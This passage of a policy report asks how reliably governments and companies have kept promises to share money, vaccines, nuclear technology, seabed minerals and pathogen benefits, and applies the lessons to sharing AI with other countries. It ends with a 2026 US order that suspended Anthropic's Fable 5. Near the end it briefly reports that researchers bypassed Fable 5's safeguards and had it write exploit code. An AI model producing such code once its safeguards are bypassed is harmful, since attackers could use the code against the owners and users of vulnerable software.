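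*Climate Finance Short-Changed, 2026 Update*, written for the charity Oxfam by Kowalzig, Cherry-Virdee and colleagues (2026), estimates that the real value of climate finance in 2024 was between $32.5 billion and $44.5 billion, at most a third of the reported total. Most of the difference comes from loans, which donors usually report at face value even though the borrower has to repay them. Oxfam's *Rich countries exaggerating “true value” of climate finance by about $100 billion* reports that $69 billion of the $106 billion in public climate finance that year was lending.

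Suppose a government lends $100 million for a water project in which adapting to climate change is a secondary aim, on terms generous enough to equal a gift of $20 million. Depending on its own conventions, the lender could report up to $100 million as climate finance. Oxfam would count 30% to 50% of the $20 million, or $6 million to $10 million, because climate is only part of the project's purpose.

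Oxfam campaigns for larger grants and has an interest in a low figure, but its method looks defensible. Some donor governments use even its lowest climate shares in their own reporting, which are 30% where climate is a secondary aim of a project and 85% where it is the main one. Using the OECD's way of valuing the gift in a loan would now raise the result only somewhat. There was never an agreed definition of what should count, and Kowalzig and colleagues accept that the official figures follow the counting practices that governments use.

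The official total is useful because it counts loans in full, and even a $100 million loan at full interest may help a country that can't otherwise borrow. But a government that lends at a profit has not shown that it will bear a cost to keep its word, so Oxfam's number is better for judging credibility. Loose counting rules also help explain how donors could exceed the goal, because they made the promise cheap to keep. Low-income countries gained little from this success, receiving $9.6 billion in 2024, about 7% of the total and less than in 2022.

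Because the $100 billion pledge set no national shares, a country could give little without breaking any promise of its own, even if it was the main reason the collective promise was late. *A fair share of climate finance?* (Pettinotti, Colenbrander and colleagues, 2025) divides the $100 billion among developed countries by income, population and emissions since 1990, weighted equally. By that formula, eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, provided their share in every year from 2021 to 2023. The United States provided 41% of its share in 2023, a shortfall of more than $26 billion. The formula is the researchers' own, and no American government ever accepted it.

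Governments could have repaired both defects when they negotiated the next goal in 2024. The *New collective quantified goal on climate finance* (2024), a decision under the UN climate convention (UNFCCC), sets a target of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries "taking the lead", but assigns no national shares. Neither this goal nor the old one specifies how much must be public money from developed countries (Watson, Schalatek and Evéquoz, *The Global Climate Finance Architecture*, 2026). Governments also widened the counting rules. They can now count all climate lending by the multilateral development banks, such as the World Bank, rather than only the portion attributable to developed countries. Those banks provided $103 billion to low- and middle-income countries in 2025, 21% more than a year earlier, according to NRDC's *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026* (2026).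 Pettinotti and colleagues think that providers will probably be on track for the new goal in 2030 even as donors cut aid. They may well be right, but meeting a goal three times as large will require much less than a tripling of developed countries' own contributions.

One climate pledge did have a named donor and a fixed sum. In 2023 Britain's Conservative government promised £1.62 billion to the Green Climate Fund, the largest UN climate fund, for 2024 to 2027. In October 2025, British and German ministers repeated in the UK government's *Open letter on climate finance* (2025) that they would be among the countries taking the lead. In May 2026, Britain's Labour government told the fund that it would pay only £815 million, about half of the pledge (Gabbatiss, 2026, *UK no longer top UN Green Climate Fund donor*). The United States had already withdrawn $4 billion in 2025.

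Britain had signed contribution agreements for its money, but the United States had never signed for the full value of its pledges. According to NRDC, the fund had therefore not counted on the American money, whereas the British cut disrupted its budget. The fund relied on Britain because it had signed, but the agreements did not make Britain pay. Before planning around a signed pledge, a recipient should ask what consequences the signer would face for breaking it.

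### Vaccines when everyone needed them

International health agencies launched COVAX in April 2020 to give people in every country access to Covid-19 vaccines, regardless of what their government could afford. It aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021, according to Itad's *Evaluating the effectiveness of Covid-19 vaccine delivery by the COVAX initiative*. *COVAX and COVID‐19 Vaccine Inequity* reports that it delivered 957 million. By December 2021, people around the world had received 9.72 billion doses, but low-income countries had obtained only 73 million, less than 1%.

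COVAX, which bought and distributed vaccines, had a target of two billion doses that depended on other people's money and factories, and no government had guaranteed those doses. Meanwhile, the governments that endorsed the scheme were arranging their own supplies. *More Pain, More Gain!* counts at least 45 advance purchase agreements that richer and some middle-income countries signed with manufacturers. The United States and Britain signed nine each, Canada eight and the European Union seven. Many of these countries had reserved enough doses to immunise their populations several times over before any regulator had approved a vaccine.

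By the time COVAX had money to spend, other buyers had bought much of the vaccine supply. The World Health Organization said that a lack of cash reserves had limited the scheme's ability to sign early contracts, according to Down To Earth's *COVID vaccines pillar COVAX to wind down by year-end*. *Public Health and Political Corporate Social Responsibility* draws on interviews with people involved in the scheme, who all described the separate national and EU deals as a major obstacle. A rich government could support equal access in public, honour every contract it had signed, and still leave poor countries waiting. African countries expected 66 million doses from COVAX in the first half of 2021 and received 18.2 million, according to *Global COVID-19 Vaccine Inequity*.

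Pledges can also fail because a government blocks the company that made them. Nearly three-quarters of COVAX's initial supply was to come from one Indian manufacturer. When a huge wave of infections hit India in March 2021, the government banned vaccine exports, which left COVAX 90 million doses short, according to *Outlook of pandemic preparedness in a post-COVID-19 world*. An American AI developer would also need its government's permission to keep a promise to share AI benefits with other countries.

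The ban is hard to condemn. Health Policy Watch's *COVAX vaccines helped avert 2.7 million COVID deaths* cites an estimate that the manufacturer's doses prevented 3.6 million deaths in India in 2021 alone. COVAX had been due to receive 80% of those doses. No plausible penalty would have made a government ship them abroad while its own citizens were dying, and most people would not want a penalty that could. Domestic need will come first in an emergency even if the promise is sincere and the contract is sound.

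COVAX later did a great deal of good, delivering nearly 1.9 billion doses to 146 economies according to Gavi (2023), the vaccine alliance that administered it. It had billions of dollars unspent when it closed at the end of 2023. But a vaccine does much less good if it arrives after a wave of infection than before it, so delivering it late partly breaks the promise. Some AI benefits are equally urgent. If a new model could find weaknesses in the software that hospitals and banks use, the leading state would want defensive tools for its own institutions in the same week that everyone else wanted them.

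These records suggest how heavily a minister might discount a promise. In 2025, donors gave 37% of the aid needed to meet the target of 0.7% of national income. They reported 83% of the climate-finance goal in the year it was due, and COVAX delivered 48% of its doses on time. The recipient in the earlier example, which needed a 40% chance of payment, would have come out ahead on the vaccine pledge and, only by the official count, on the climate pledge, but not on aid. But these percentages are totals across many countries, and the African countries that received 28% of their expected doses did much worse than COVAX recipients overall.

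### Promises that governments largely kept

The usual example of success is the Multilateral Fund of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. A 1990 amendment created the fund to cover the extra costs developing countries face in giving up those chemicals. In the fund's first three decades, donors paid over $4 billion, more than 90% of what they owed.

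Several features set the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund apart. Each donor's contribution follows the UN's scale of assessments, so it is clear which country has missed a payment. Every three years, governments negotiate the total based on estimated costs that can be checked, such as the cost of converting a refrigerator factory. Developing countries hold half the seats on the committee that spends the money.

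Above all, the donors still needed the recipients' cooperation. India and China had stayed outside the treaty until it offered finance, and if they had gone on expanding production they could have undone much of what the donors achieved at home. The amended treaty states that developing countries' compliance will depend on effective delivery of the promised money and technology. Donors that stopped paying before the phase-out was complete would therefore have put their own citizens' protection from ultraviolet radiation at risk.

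That gave donors a large continuing stake in the relationship, but the Multilateral Fund also cost them very little. Four billion dollars over thirty years is less than the world's donors now spend on aid in two weeks. The fund might have worked even with a worse design because it was cheap, and one case isn't enough to tell whether the design or the low cost explains its success. It does suggest that a third country should prefer to offer something it has to renew every year, such as enforcing AI safety rules.

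The United States kept its promise under the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR), even though the recipients could not have punished a default and Congress had to approve the money every year, as with any other aid. President George W. Bush proposed the plan in 2003, promising $15 billion over five years, mostly for African countries. Congress approved more than $18 billion, and by 2008 the programme had met its target of supporting treatment for two million people. By 2024 it supported more than 20 million.

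PEPFAR had a single donor, the United States, so a shortfall could not be hidden in a collective total, and it had a result that anyone could count. People on HIV treatment need it for life, so a cut would harm identifiable patients. The programme also had committed supporters in both American parties, including many evangelical Christians. They deterred attacks on the programme much as a penalty would, because a politician who attacked it would have to answer to them.

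This protection was only partial. The aid freeze of January 2025 interrupted PEPFAR's services, despite a waiver for some life-saving treatment. When Congress cancelled foreign aid funds that July, senators removed a proposed $400 million cut to PEPFAR from the bill. Yet the OECD projects that aid for population and reproductive health, the category that includes HIV, will fall by up to 54.1% between 2024 and 2026. For two decades the programme had depended on successive governments wanting to continue it, and it was in trouble soon after a government that wanted large cuts took office. A promise to share AI benefits could likewise last a long time on domestic support alone, but people in the recipient country would have no vote in an election that could end it.

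Another way to protect money from changes of government is to keep it out of national budgets. The UN's Adaptation Fund, which helps poorer countries cope with climate change, is to receive 5% of the credits from the Paris Agreement's new carbon market, as NRDC notes. No parliament has to approve the transfer each year, but the fund's income is still uncertain because it depends on how many credits the market generates and at what price they sell.

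### How far the record applies to AI

Most aid, climate-finance and vaccine pledges were promises to give money or scarce goods to countries that could offer little in return. They are much weaker evidence about promises that the giver profits from keeping, such as a company's promise to keep selling AI services in Nairobi.

The 2025 aid figures are consistent with this distinction, but they may reflect which governments cut aid more than which forms of aid were safest. Direct grants fell by 29.1% and loans to governments by 10.3%, while aid through investments in private companies rose by 13.1%. However, the United States made by far the deepest cuts, and it gives nearly all its aid as grants. Japan and France lend much more and cut much less.

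Aid to Ukraine better illustrates self-interest. In 2025 American aid to the country fell by 91.1%, but 23 other donor governments increased theirs, and the EU's institutions raised their support by 65.2%, much of it in loans. Ukraine received more that year than all of the world's least developed countries together. European governments regard Ukraine's survival as part of their own security, and most don't see Malawi's that way. A third country that supplies something the AI leader badly needs could expect better treatment than the average aid recipient. The American reversal also shows how fast a government's view of its interests can change, even when the situation itself has changed much less.

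The comparison with vaccines also depends on scarcity, because a dose sent to Ghana can't also go to Ohio, whereas any number of people can use the same published model file. COVAX is therefore a better guide to promises of computing power, and of services that need a lot of it, than to promises of open weights. A leading state might still withhold a model for strategic reasons, but such reasons had little to do with how vaccines were rationed.

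It is also unclear what would have happened without the pledges. Aid might have been even lower without the 0.7% target, and the $100 billion goal may have helped to raise climate finance, which was reported at only about $52 billion in 2013. A target can help and still be too unreliable for a country to give up an AI programme in exchange for it.

This record mostly covers Western pledges. China is not one of the 34 donor governments, and under the UN climate convention it counts as a developing country, so it owed nothing towards either financial target. The failures of American and European pledges therefore don't show that a Chinese promise would be more reliable.

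## Treaties that promised to share a technology or a common resource

Most aid and climate pledges required very little of the recipients, so the recipients had little to withhold when the money failed to arrive. Other agreements were closer to a trade. Countries renounced nuclear weapons in return for help with civilian reactors, accepted mining of the deep seabed in return for a share of the minerals, and gave vaccine makers virus samples in return for vaccines. The minister considering an AI offer would be making a similar exchange, and would want to know whether countries that gave something in return were more likely to receive what they were promised.

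### Reactors for countries that renounced the bomb

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to a new international agency, which would store it and supply it to other countries for electricity, medicine and farming. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 but never held much fuel. Under the programme that followed Eisenhower's proposal, Atoms for Peace, the United States instead supplied reactors, training and uranium mainly through separate agreements with dozens of countries, which then depended on Washington.

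The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made the exchange legally binding. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper on access to AI models, describes a core bargain in which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, and the nuclear powers agreed in return to pursue disarmament and to share peaceful nuclear technology with countries that complied with IAEA safeguards. American and Soviet negotiators had originally wanted only the ban. Other governments objected that this would permanently divide the world into haves and have-nots, and they could demand something in return because several of them, including West Germany and Italy, could have built a bomb. The negotiators added the promise to share during 1967 and 1968.

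All parties undertake in Article IV of the treaty to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful uses. The article sets no quantity, price or date and names no supplier. A government can refuse to sell a reactor to a particular country and still say that it facilitates exchange in general.

Enforcement applies mostly to recipients. IAEA inspectors check whether recipients have diverted material to weapons, but nobody checks whether suppliers provide what they promised. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) notes that even when a recipient commits a violation, the agency can only report it to the UN Security Council. A recipient with a complaint about Article IV would get little help there, because the treaty's five recognised nuclear powers each hold a veto.

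Suppliers nevertheless shared a lot. About thirty countries now run nuclear power stations, and many more use nuclear technology in hospitals and laboratories. About forty countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have them, though American security guarantees probably explain part of this. The sharing may also have worked against the treaty's purpose. Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, but that joining the treaty made this less likely. Trager's *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* describes a robust debate over whether the regime built around the IAEA has done more harm than good.

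Countries gained less by joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty when non-members could get the same technology. In the treaty's first years, suppliers also sold to countries that had not joined. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, most major suppliers began to require customers to join a nonproliferation agreement, and the prospect of civilian technology persuaded some governments to sign. But in 2008 the suppliers exempted India, which had never joined the treaty and had kept its weapons. A country that had given up the option of a bomb in return for access could fairly ask what it had gained. A country that ends its own AI programme in exchange for access would have the same complaint if the leading state later sold that access to everyone.

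The treaty initially had a term of 25 years, after which its members were to decide whether to renew it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, so recipients also lost the chance to make each renewal depend on what the nuclear powers had done. Those powers promised to pursue disarmament but still hold about 12,000 warheads, most of them American or Russian. Members can still leave at three months' notice, as North Korea announced in 2003, but threatening to leave is too drastic a response to a delayed reactor.

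Compliance with an AI version of the bargain would be harder to inspect. Inspectors can weigh uranium to check whether any is missing, but copying a model file leaves the original in place. Time is also short. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reports the criticism that the IAEA, founded in 1957, did not acquire its fuller verification powers until 1997, which may be too slow for AI.

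### Tarapur and the fuel bank

India had no claim under Article IV, but in 1963 the United States had agreed by contract to supply enriched uranium for thirty years to two American-built reactors at Tarapur. India agreed to buy their fuel only from the United States and to accept inspection of the plant. The plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear test came from a different reactor, which Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

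Congress responded with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which barred nuclear fuel exports to countries like India unless they opened all their nuclear sites to inspection. After a grace period of about two years, this condition applied to existing contracts too. The Tarapur agreement had required inspection only of Tarapur, and India refused to go further. In 1980 the American nuclear regulator declined to license two fuel shipments. President Carter overruled it, and the Senate let his decision stand by 48 votes to 46. In 1982 the governments settled the dispute by having France supply the fuel instead.

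Each side could claim that the other had betrayed its trust. India had used peaceful assistance to carry out a nuclear explosion, and Congress had changed the terms of a contract India had already signed. The Tarapur reactors kept running because India still had leverage. Indian officials suggested that if the United States stopped supplying fuel, India would no longer be bound to allow inspections at Tarapur or to refrain from extracting plutonium from the spent fuel. Carter wanted to preserve those restrictions, so India's leverage came partly from fuel the United States had already delivered. A country that lost access to an online AI service would have no comparable material to bargain with.

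India also had time, since it stretched its uranium by running the reactors at reduced power, and four years passed between the new law and the French deal. When India negotiated a new nuclear agreement with the United States in 2007, it asked for protection against another cut-off like the one at Tarapur. The United States agreed to support an Indian fuel reserve for the lifetime of the reactors, and to help convene other suppliers, such as Russia and France, if deliveries stopped. Those terms make a cut-off less damaging, so they are useful even to a buyer who doubts the seller's word.

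Smaller countries can now draw on a common reserve of uranium at the IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan. In 2006 the investor Warren Buffett offered $50 million for it through an American charity, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, on condition that governments gave $100 million. The first uranium arrived in October 2019, almost 66 years after Eisenhower's speech. The bank holds up to 90 tonnes, roughly one full load for a large reactor. Because the IAEA owns the uranium, a supplier's parliament has no vote on releasing it, though shipments still have to cross Kazakhstan and a neighbouring country.

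The IAEA's fuel bank will sell to a member that cannot buy fuel elsewhere and whose supply has failed for reasons other than a technical or commercial dispute. The member must pay the market price in advance and have all its peaceful nuclear activities under IAEA safeguards. India would not have qualified in 1980. The bank protects countries that meet these conditions from losing fuel in a political dispute with a supplier, and it leaves suppliers free to demand safeguards. No country drew on it in its first five years, perhaps because it discourages suppliers from cutting off fuel or because the uranium market worked well.

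A reserve of AI would be cheap to create, because a model file costs almost nothing to copy, but it would soon become outdated. Uranium delivered in 2019 can still fuel a reactor, whereas a country that stored a leading language model that autumn might have chosen OpenAI's GPT-2, which often became incoherent after a few paragraphs. To remain useful, the reserve would need new models every few months and computers able to run them. The supplier could stop sending new models, so the country would still depend on the supplier whose default it was insuring against.

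### Why a follower might prefer technology to cash

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which a follower agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Unlike the buyer at Tarapur, who depended on deliveries, the follower is capable of competing with the leader. In the model, such a pact can be self-enforcing, even in some cases where the leader could not credibly promise to pay the follower money.

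In the model, two states do research. Each discovery brings immediate benefits, but research sometimes causes accidents that harm both states. At some unknown point, a breakthrough will give whichever state reaches it first a lasting advantage and impose a lasting cost on the other. Under the pact, the follower stops its research, and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one. If either state cheats, both return to the race.

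Suppose the leader has made ten discoveries, the follower has made seven, and the leader makes one more each year. If the leader pays the follower cash not to race, the count after five years is 15 to 7. If the follower then has no realistic chance of catching up, the leader can stop paying. The follower expects this, so it would rather resume racing a year earlier, while it still has a chance. But then the leader has no reason to make the last payment before that. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, so the deal can fail before it begins.

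If the leader hands over one discovery a year instead, the count after five years is 15 to 12. The gap is still three, so the follower's threat to race is as serious as at the start. In the incentive constraint, D ≤ qP + F, sharing technology keeps F from shrinking, because the leader would still lose a great deal if the relationship ended. Cash can also work in the model, for instance when discoveries come so slowly that the follower can expect many years of payments.

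When the rewards for winning are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. A follower that is close behind would rather try to win, while a leader can ignore a follower that is very far behind and keep its discoveries to itself. But a leader may share even with a distant follower if it is worried enough that the follower's research might cause accidents that would hurt the leader. This gives some leverage to countries that could never win a race but could do dangerous research.

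The bargains do not require perfect monitoring by either side. Suppose the leader cannot tell whether the follower is doing secret research. The follower already receives useful discoveries for free. To cheat, it would have to pay for its own research and risk an accident that exposed the work. If the breakthrough is probably many years away, cheating may not be worthwhile, so the leader can share without inspections. If the breakthrough may be close, the follower might well cheat, so the leader won't agree to the bargain.

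The follower might also be unable to see what the leader has discovered. The two can then agree on a timetable, with one transfer every few years, so that the follower only has to check whether each transfer arrives. But an honest leader whose research has gone badly may have nothing new to hand over when a transfer is due. The follower can't distinguish this from cheating, so the pact may collapse even though nobody cheated.

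The model is less encouraging for third countries than it first appears. The leader never shares the final breakthrough, and the model ends once someone reaches it, so it doesn't support a promise to share the gains afterwards. Access to an AI system on the leader's servers would also work more like cash than like shared technology if it didn't help the follower build its own system. Few countries, most obviously China, are close enough behind the United States to threaten it with a race.

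Weaker countries might still benefit from joining a treaty alongside a stronger country that also trails the leaders. Countries capable of building a bomb did much to secure Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it applied to every member, including those with no prospect of building one. A small state that negotiates alone with Washington or Beijing gives up that advantage.

### Minerals on the deep seabed

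Metal-rich lumps called nodules lie on the Pacific seabed, much of which belongs to no country. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declared the minerals in areas outside national control the common heritage of mankind. It provided for an International Seabed Authority to license mining and share the proceeds, and for an international mining company called the Enterprise. Developing countries would accept mining by foreign companies in return for a share of the minerals, the revenue and the technology.

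The convention was much stricter about technology than Article IV. Every mining company had to agree to make its technology available to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms whenever the Authority asked and the Enterprise could not obtain it on the open market. Developing countries that mined in areas reserved for them had a similar right. The duty would have lasted until ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production, and a company that refused could have faced penalties.

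President Reagan declined to sign the convention in 1982 and named compulsory technology transfer among his reasons. Most other industrial countries did not ratify it either. By late 1993 sixty countries had ratified it, enough to bring it into force, but nearly all were developing countries. The seabed regime was about to begin without most of the states that could fund it or mine under it.

In 1994 governments agreed to drop the duty to transfer technology. The Enterprise and developing countries must now look for technology on the open market or through joint ventures. If they fail, the Authority may ask companies and their governments to cooperate, in a way consistent with intellectual property rights. The original clause was probably the most demanding technology-sharing promise that governments had ever written down, but it never bound the states that had the technology and never produced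 a transfer.

Another part of the bargain, the reservation of mine sites, survived. A company applying for a nodule site generally has to propose an area large enough for two mines, with survey data, and divide it into halves of equal estimated value. The Authority reserves one half for the Enterprise or for developing countries, and the company explores the other. Since the company doesn't know which half it will get, it has reason to divide the area fairly. It also gives up the reserved half before it receives its own contract, so it can't later default on this part of the deal.

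However, the reserved sites did not enable poor countries to mine on their own. Nauru and Tonga lacked the money and equipment to explore their sites, so they sponsored subsidiaries of a Canadian firm now called The Metals Company. A third country that received AI chips or model files in advance might similarly have to rely on a foreign company to use them.

The United States never joined the convention, although it signed the 1994 changes. In 1980, Congress had passed its own seabed mining law and created a revenue-sharing fund, to be financed by a tax of 0.75% of the minerals' market value. The fund was to pay what the United States owed other nations under a future seabed treaty, if one took effect for the country within ten years. No treaty did, and no company mined anything, so the fund was empty when the tax lapsed in 1990.

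In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up licences under the 1980 law and to report on whether an international benefit-sharing mechanism would be feasible. The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied within days. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) reports that the US ocean agency has certified the company's exploration application, the first certification under that law since Trump took office, and that conservation groups sued in September over a lack of public information. The company expects a decision on its exploration licence and mining permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

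James (2026), in *A Vancouver Company’s Role in the Race to Mine the Seabed*, objects that the American route lets companies bypass UN protections. The Authority has no power over a state outside the convention. Its members could refuse to buy the minerals, or act against contracts that the company's subsidiaries hold with the Authority, but neither would stop an American permit. The Authority still lacks rules for commercial mining, and Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal* reports another delay at the council's July 2026 meeting. Without commercial mining there have been no royalties to share, and developing countries have so far gained mainly training places and reserved sites.

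Third countries would have a weaker claim to AI than to the seabed. Nodules in international waters had no owner, so developing countries could dispute anyone's right to take them. An advanced AI system is private property on the leading state's territory. To share it, that state would have to compel its own companies to hand over their most valuable secrets. Reagan refused to compel such transfers even for equipment that nobody had yet used commercially. The 1980 law gave him an alternative to the treaty, whereas an AI leader could withhold its technology without passing a law.

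### Virus samples for vaccines

In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of bird flu virus to the World Health Organization (WHO). Its health minister had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain, and she feared that Indonesians would not be able to afford it. Countries had sent flu viruses to WHO's laboratory network for decades, and companies had used them without owing anything in return. Indonesia made few vaccines, but vaccine makers needed its virus samples.

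WHO's members replaced the old practice in 2011 with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Governments agreed to quickly share samples of flu viruses that could cause a pandemic. A vaccine maker that receives samples signs a contract with WHO and chooses at least two commitments from a list. The options include donating at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine as it is produced, reserving at least 10% for WHO at affordable prices, and licensing its methods to manufacturers in developing countries. Companies that use the laboratory network also together pay about $28 million a year, half its running costs.

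This arrangement avoids one weakness of the seabed convention, because the companies that own the product make the promise themselves. Their contracts bind them, although the framework does not bind governments as a treaty would. WHO also keeps some leverage after signing, because flu viruses change constantly and a company that broke its promise might need new samples from the network later.

The money has arrived and paid for laboratories and disease surveillance in poorer countries. WHO has also secured rights to hundreds of millions of doses, but no flu pandemic has occurred since 2009, so nobody knows whether companies would deliver them. The governments that host the factories have not signed these contracts and could ban exports in an emergency, as India did when COVAX was waiting for its vaccines.

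Copying has since weakened the exchange. In 2013 Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of a new flu strain, and within days the drug company Novartis and its partners built a virus for vaccine production from it, without waiting for a physical sample. A country that supplies AI developers with medical records or recordings of its languages has the same difficulty, because a company needs to receive a dataset only once. Minerals and electricity give a supplier more lasting leverage than data do.

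After Covid-19, WHO's members tried to extend the bargain to other diseases by adopting the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. Under Article 12 ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025), each participating manufacturer is to give WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of its production of vaccines, treatments and tests during a pandemic. Manufacturers must donate at least 10% of production, and WHO can buy the rest of the 20% at affordable prices. Because the share comes from current production, poor countries would not have to wait until richer buyers had finished. A promised share of AI computing time could work the same way.

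The text is weaker elsewhere. Manufacturers choose whether to participate, and governments only "recognize the importance" of keeping emergency trade restrictions targeted and temporary, so another export ban remains possible. According to *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025), the production share was a key request of developing countries, and technology transfer was the last point in dispute, with some countries insisting that it be strictly voluntary. The final wording asks governments to promote technology transfer "as mutually agreed", so companies can refuse to share their technology, as they can under the 1994 seabed agreement.

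Even the production share is not yet in force. CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO* explains that countries cannot sign the agreement until WHO's members adopt an annex on how to exchange samples and benefits, and that it then needs 60 ratifications. The members missed their May 2026 deadline for the annex and gave themselves another year. The BBC's *WHO agrees legally binding pandemic treaty* reported that the agreement will not bind the United States, which left the final negotiations after President Trump decided to withdraw from WHO.

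The members still disagree about when a user of samples or data should become legally bound to share. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, reports that more than 80 states have proposed standard contracts that would impose enforceable duties from the moment of access. The European Union and other industrial countries warned against imposing the full duties at the earliest stages of research, because this could burden small companies and encourage users to bypass the system. African governments want the countries that supply samples and raw data to keep control of them, while the EU wants to build on existing laboratories and databases.

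WHO members reached some convergence but no consensus at the September meeting (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). In November they restated their aim of finishing the PABS annex by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). Developing countries have reason to be careful. Wiaterek and Snoeij observe that poorer countries have usually not received the products developed from their genetic resources, despite several international agreements.

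Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, thinks both sides are wrong to make benefit sharing a condition of access to pathogens and their sequences. Companies can often obtain a pathogen or its sequence from another source, and it may be impractical to prove which sample led to which product. Restricting information also slows research during a pandemic. Love wants governments to enforce benefit sharing when a company applies for authorisation to sell a vaccine or treatment, because a company cannot easily avoid that step.

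Third countries could adapt this idea to AI. A government could require a provider to offer cheap access for schools and hospitals as a condition of selling to businesses in the country, without having to prove that the provider had trained its model on local data. The condition would have little force in a small market, because the provider could leave, and none over open models that people download from abroad. India, or a group of African countries with common licensing rules, would have more leverage because they could withhold access to a larger market, and the provider would need their permission for as long as it wanted to sell there.

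## AI access that the provider can withdraw

India kept the Tarapur reactors running after American fuel shipments stopped, because it still had uranium from earlier deliveries. A country cut off by a foreign AI provider might still have a complete working model, or it might have nothing comparable to India's uranium, depending on the form in which it received the AI.

### What a country still has the next day

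Most customers use AI by sending prompts over the internet to the provider's computers, which return answers, so they never see the model's weights, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. A health ministry that lost this access would keep its records, the answers it had already received and any software the model had written for it. But a telephone line that used the model to advise patients would stop working. The ministry would usually also lose any version of the model it had paid to adapt with its own medical data, since that version would be on the provider's servers.

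Some governments want the model to run in a data centre on their own soil. This can keep sensitive records in the country, but it does much less to secure access, because the provider can encrypt the weights and keep the keys. A government that seized the data centre would get valuable chips but probably not a usable model. Most of the chips in Qatar's agreement with the United States may go to American-run data centres of this kind. Qatar would have more control over the chips meant for its national AI company.

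Chips that a country owns keep working after an export ban, but the country can't easily replace those that fail, and the manufacturer may stop supplying repairs and software updates. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 220 interruptions from faulty chips or chip memory during 54 days of training on 16,384 Nvidia chips. At that rate, faults would affect about 9% of the chips in a year, although some faulty chips need only a restart. The country's stock would also fall behind as competitors elsewhere bought newer chips that do more work for the same electricity.

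A country that has a model's open weights can copy, adapt and run them for as long as it has suitable chips, even if the developer is ordered to withdraw access. It has no claim on the next model, however. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recommends maintaining open-weight models as a fallback. It also shows how a country can reduce its dependence on foreign models but still depend on foreign chips. Japan's Noetra initiative is developing Japanese models for robots and factories, but plans to run them on about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which leaves it exposed to American export controls.

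### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic's Mythos models are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 9 June 2026 the company released Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for defending their own systems. It also released Fable 5, the same underlying model with strong safeguards, to the general public. The US government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to a person close to the company cited in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

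On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Its main sentence, published by NewsTimes (2026), required a licence before any export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person anywhere, including foreigners on Anthropic's own staff. The order also covered transfers within a foreign country, so Anthropic could not have avoided it by hosting the models abroad.

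The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

Customers abroad lost less than the alarm suggested. The models were three days old, so few hospitals or banks could have come to depend on Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) also confirmed that all its other models would stay available. The same order would have done far more damage if customers had been using the model for a year, and they would still have had only an hour and a half of warning, even if Anthropic had told them at once.

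#### The security case

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Lutnick wrote in his letter that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, an official said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official added that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks.

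This concern was reasonable in general. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts, and a government shouldn't have to wait for an attack before it acts. But the Amazon report was weak support for such a drastic step. Anthropic found that every other model it tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including older Claude models and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

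The order's legal basis was also new. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The letter applied that rule to every foreigner in the world. The department had also concluded in three published opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give it power over remote access. One customer, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued, while Anthropic chose to negotiate.

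If Washington cuts off access only when a model is truly dangerous, a third country can expect to keep most of what it uses. But France lost access in June because of a risk that concerned China and Russia, and it had no chance to argue that it posed no such risk.

#### How access came back

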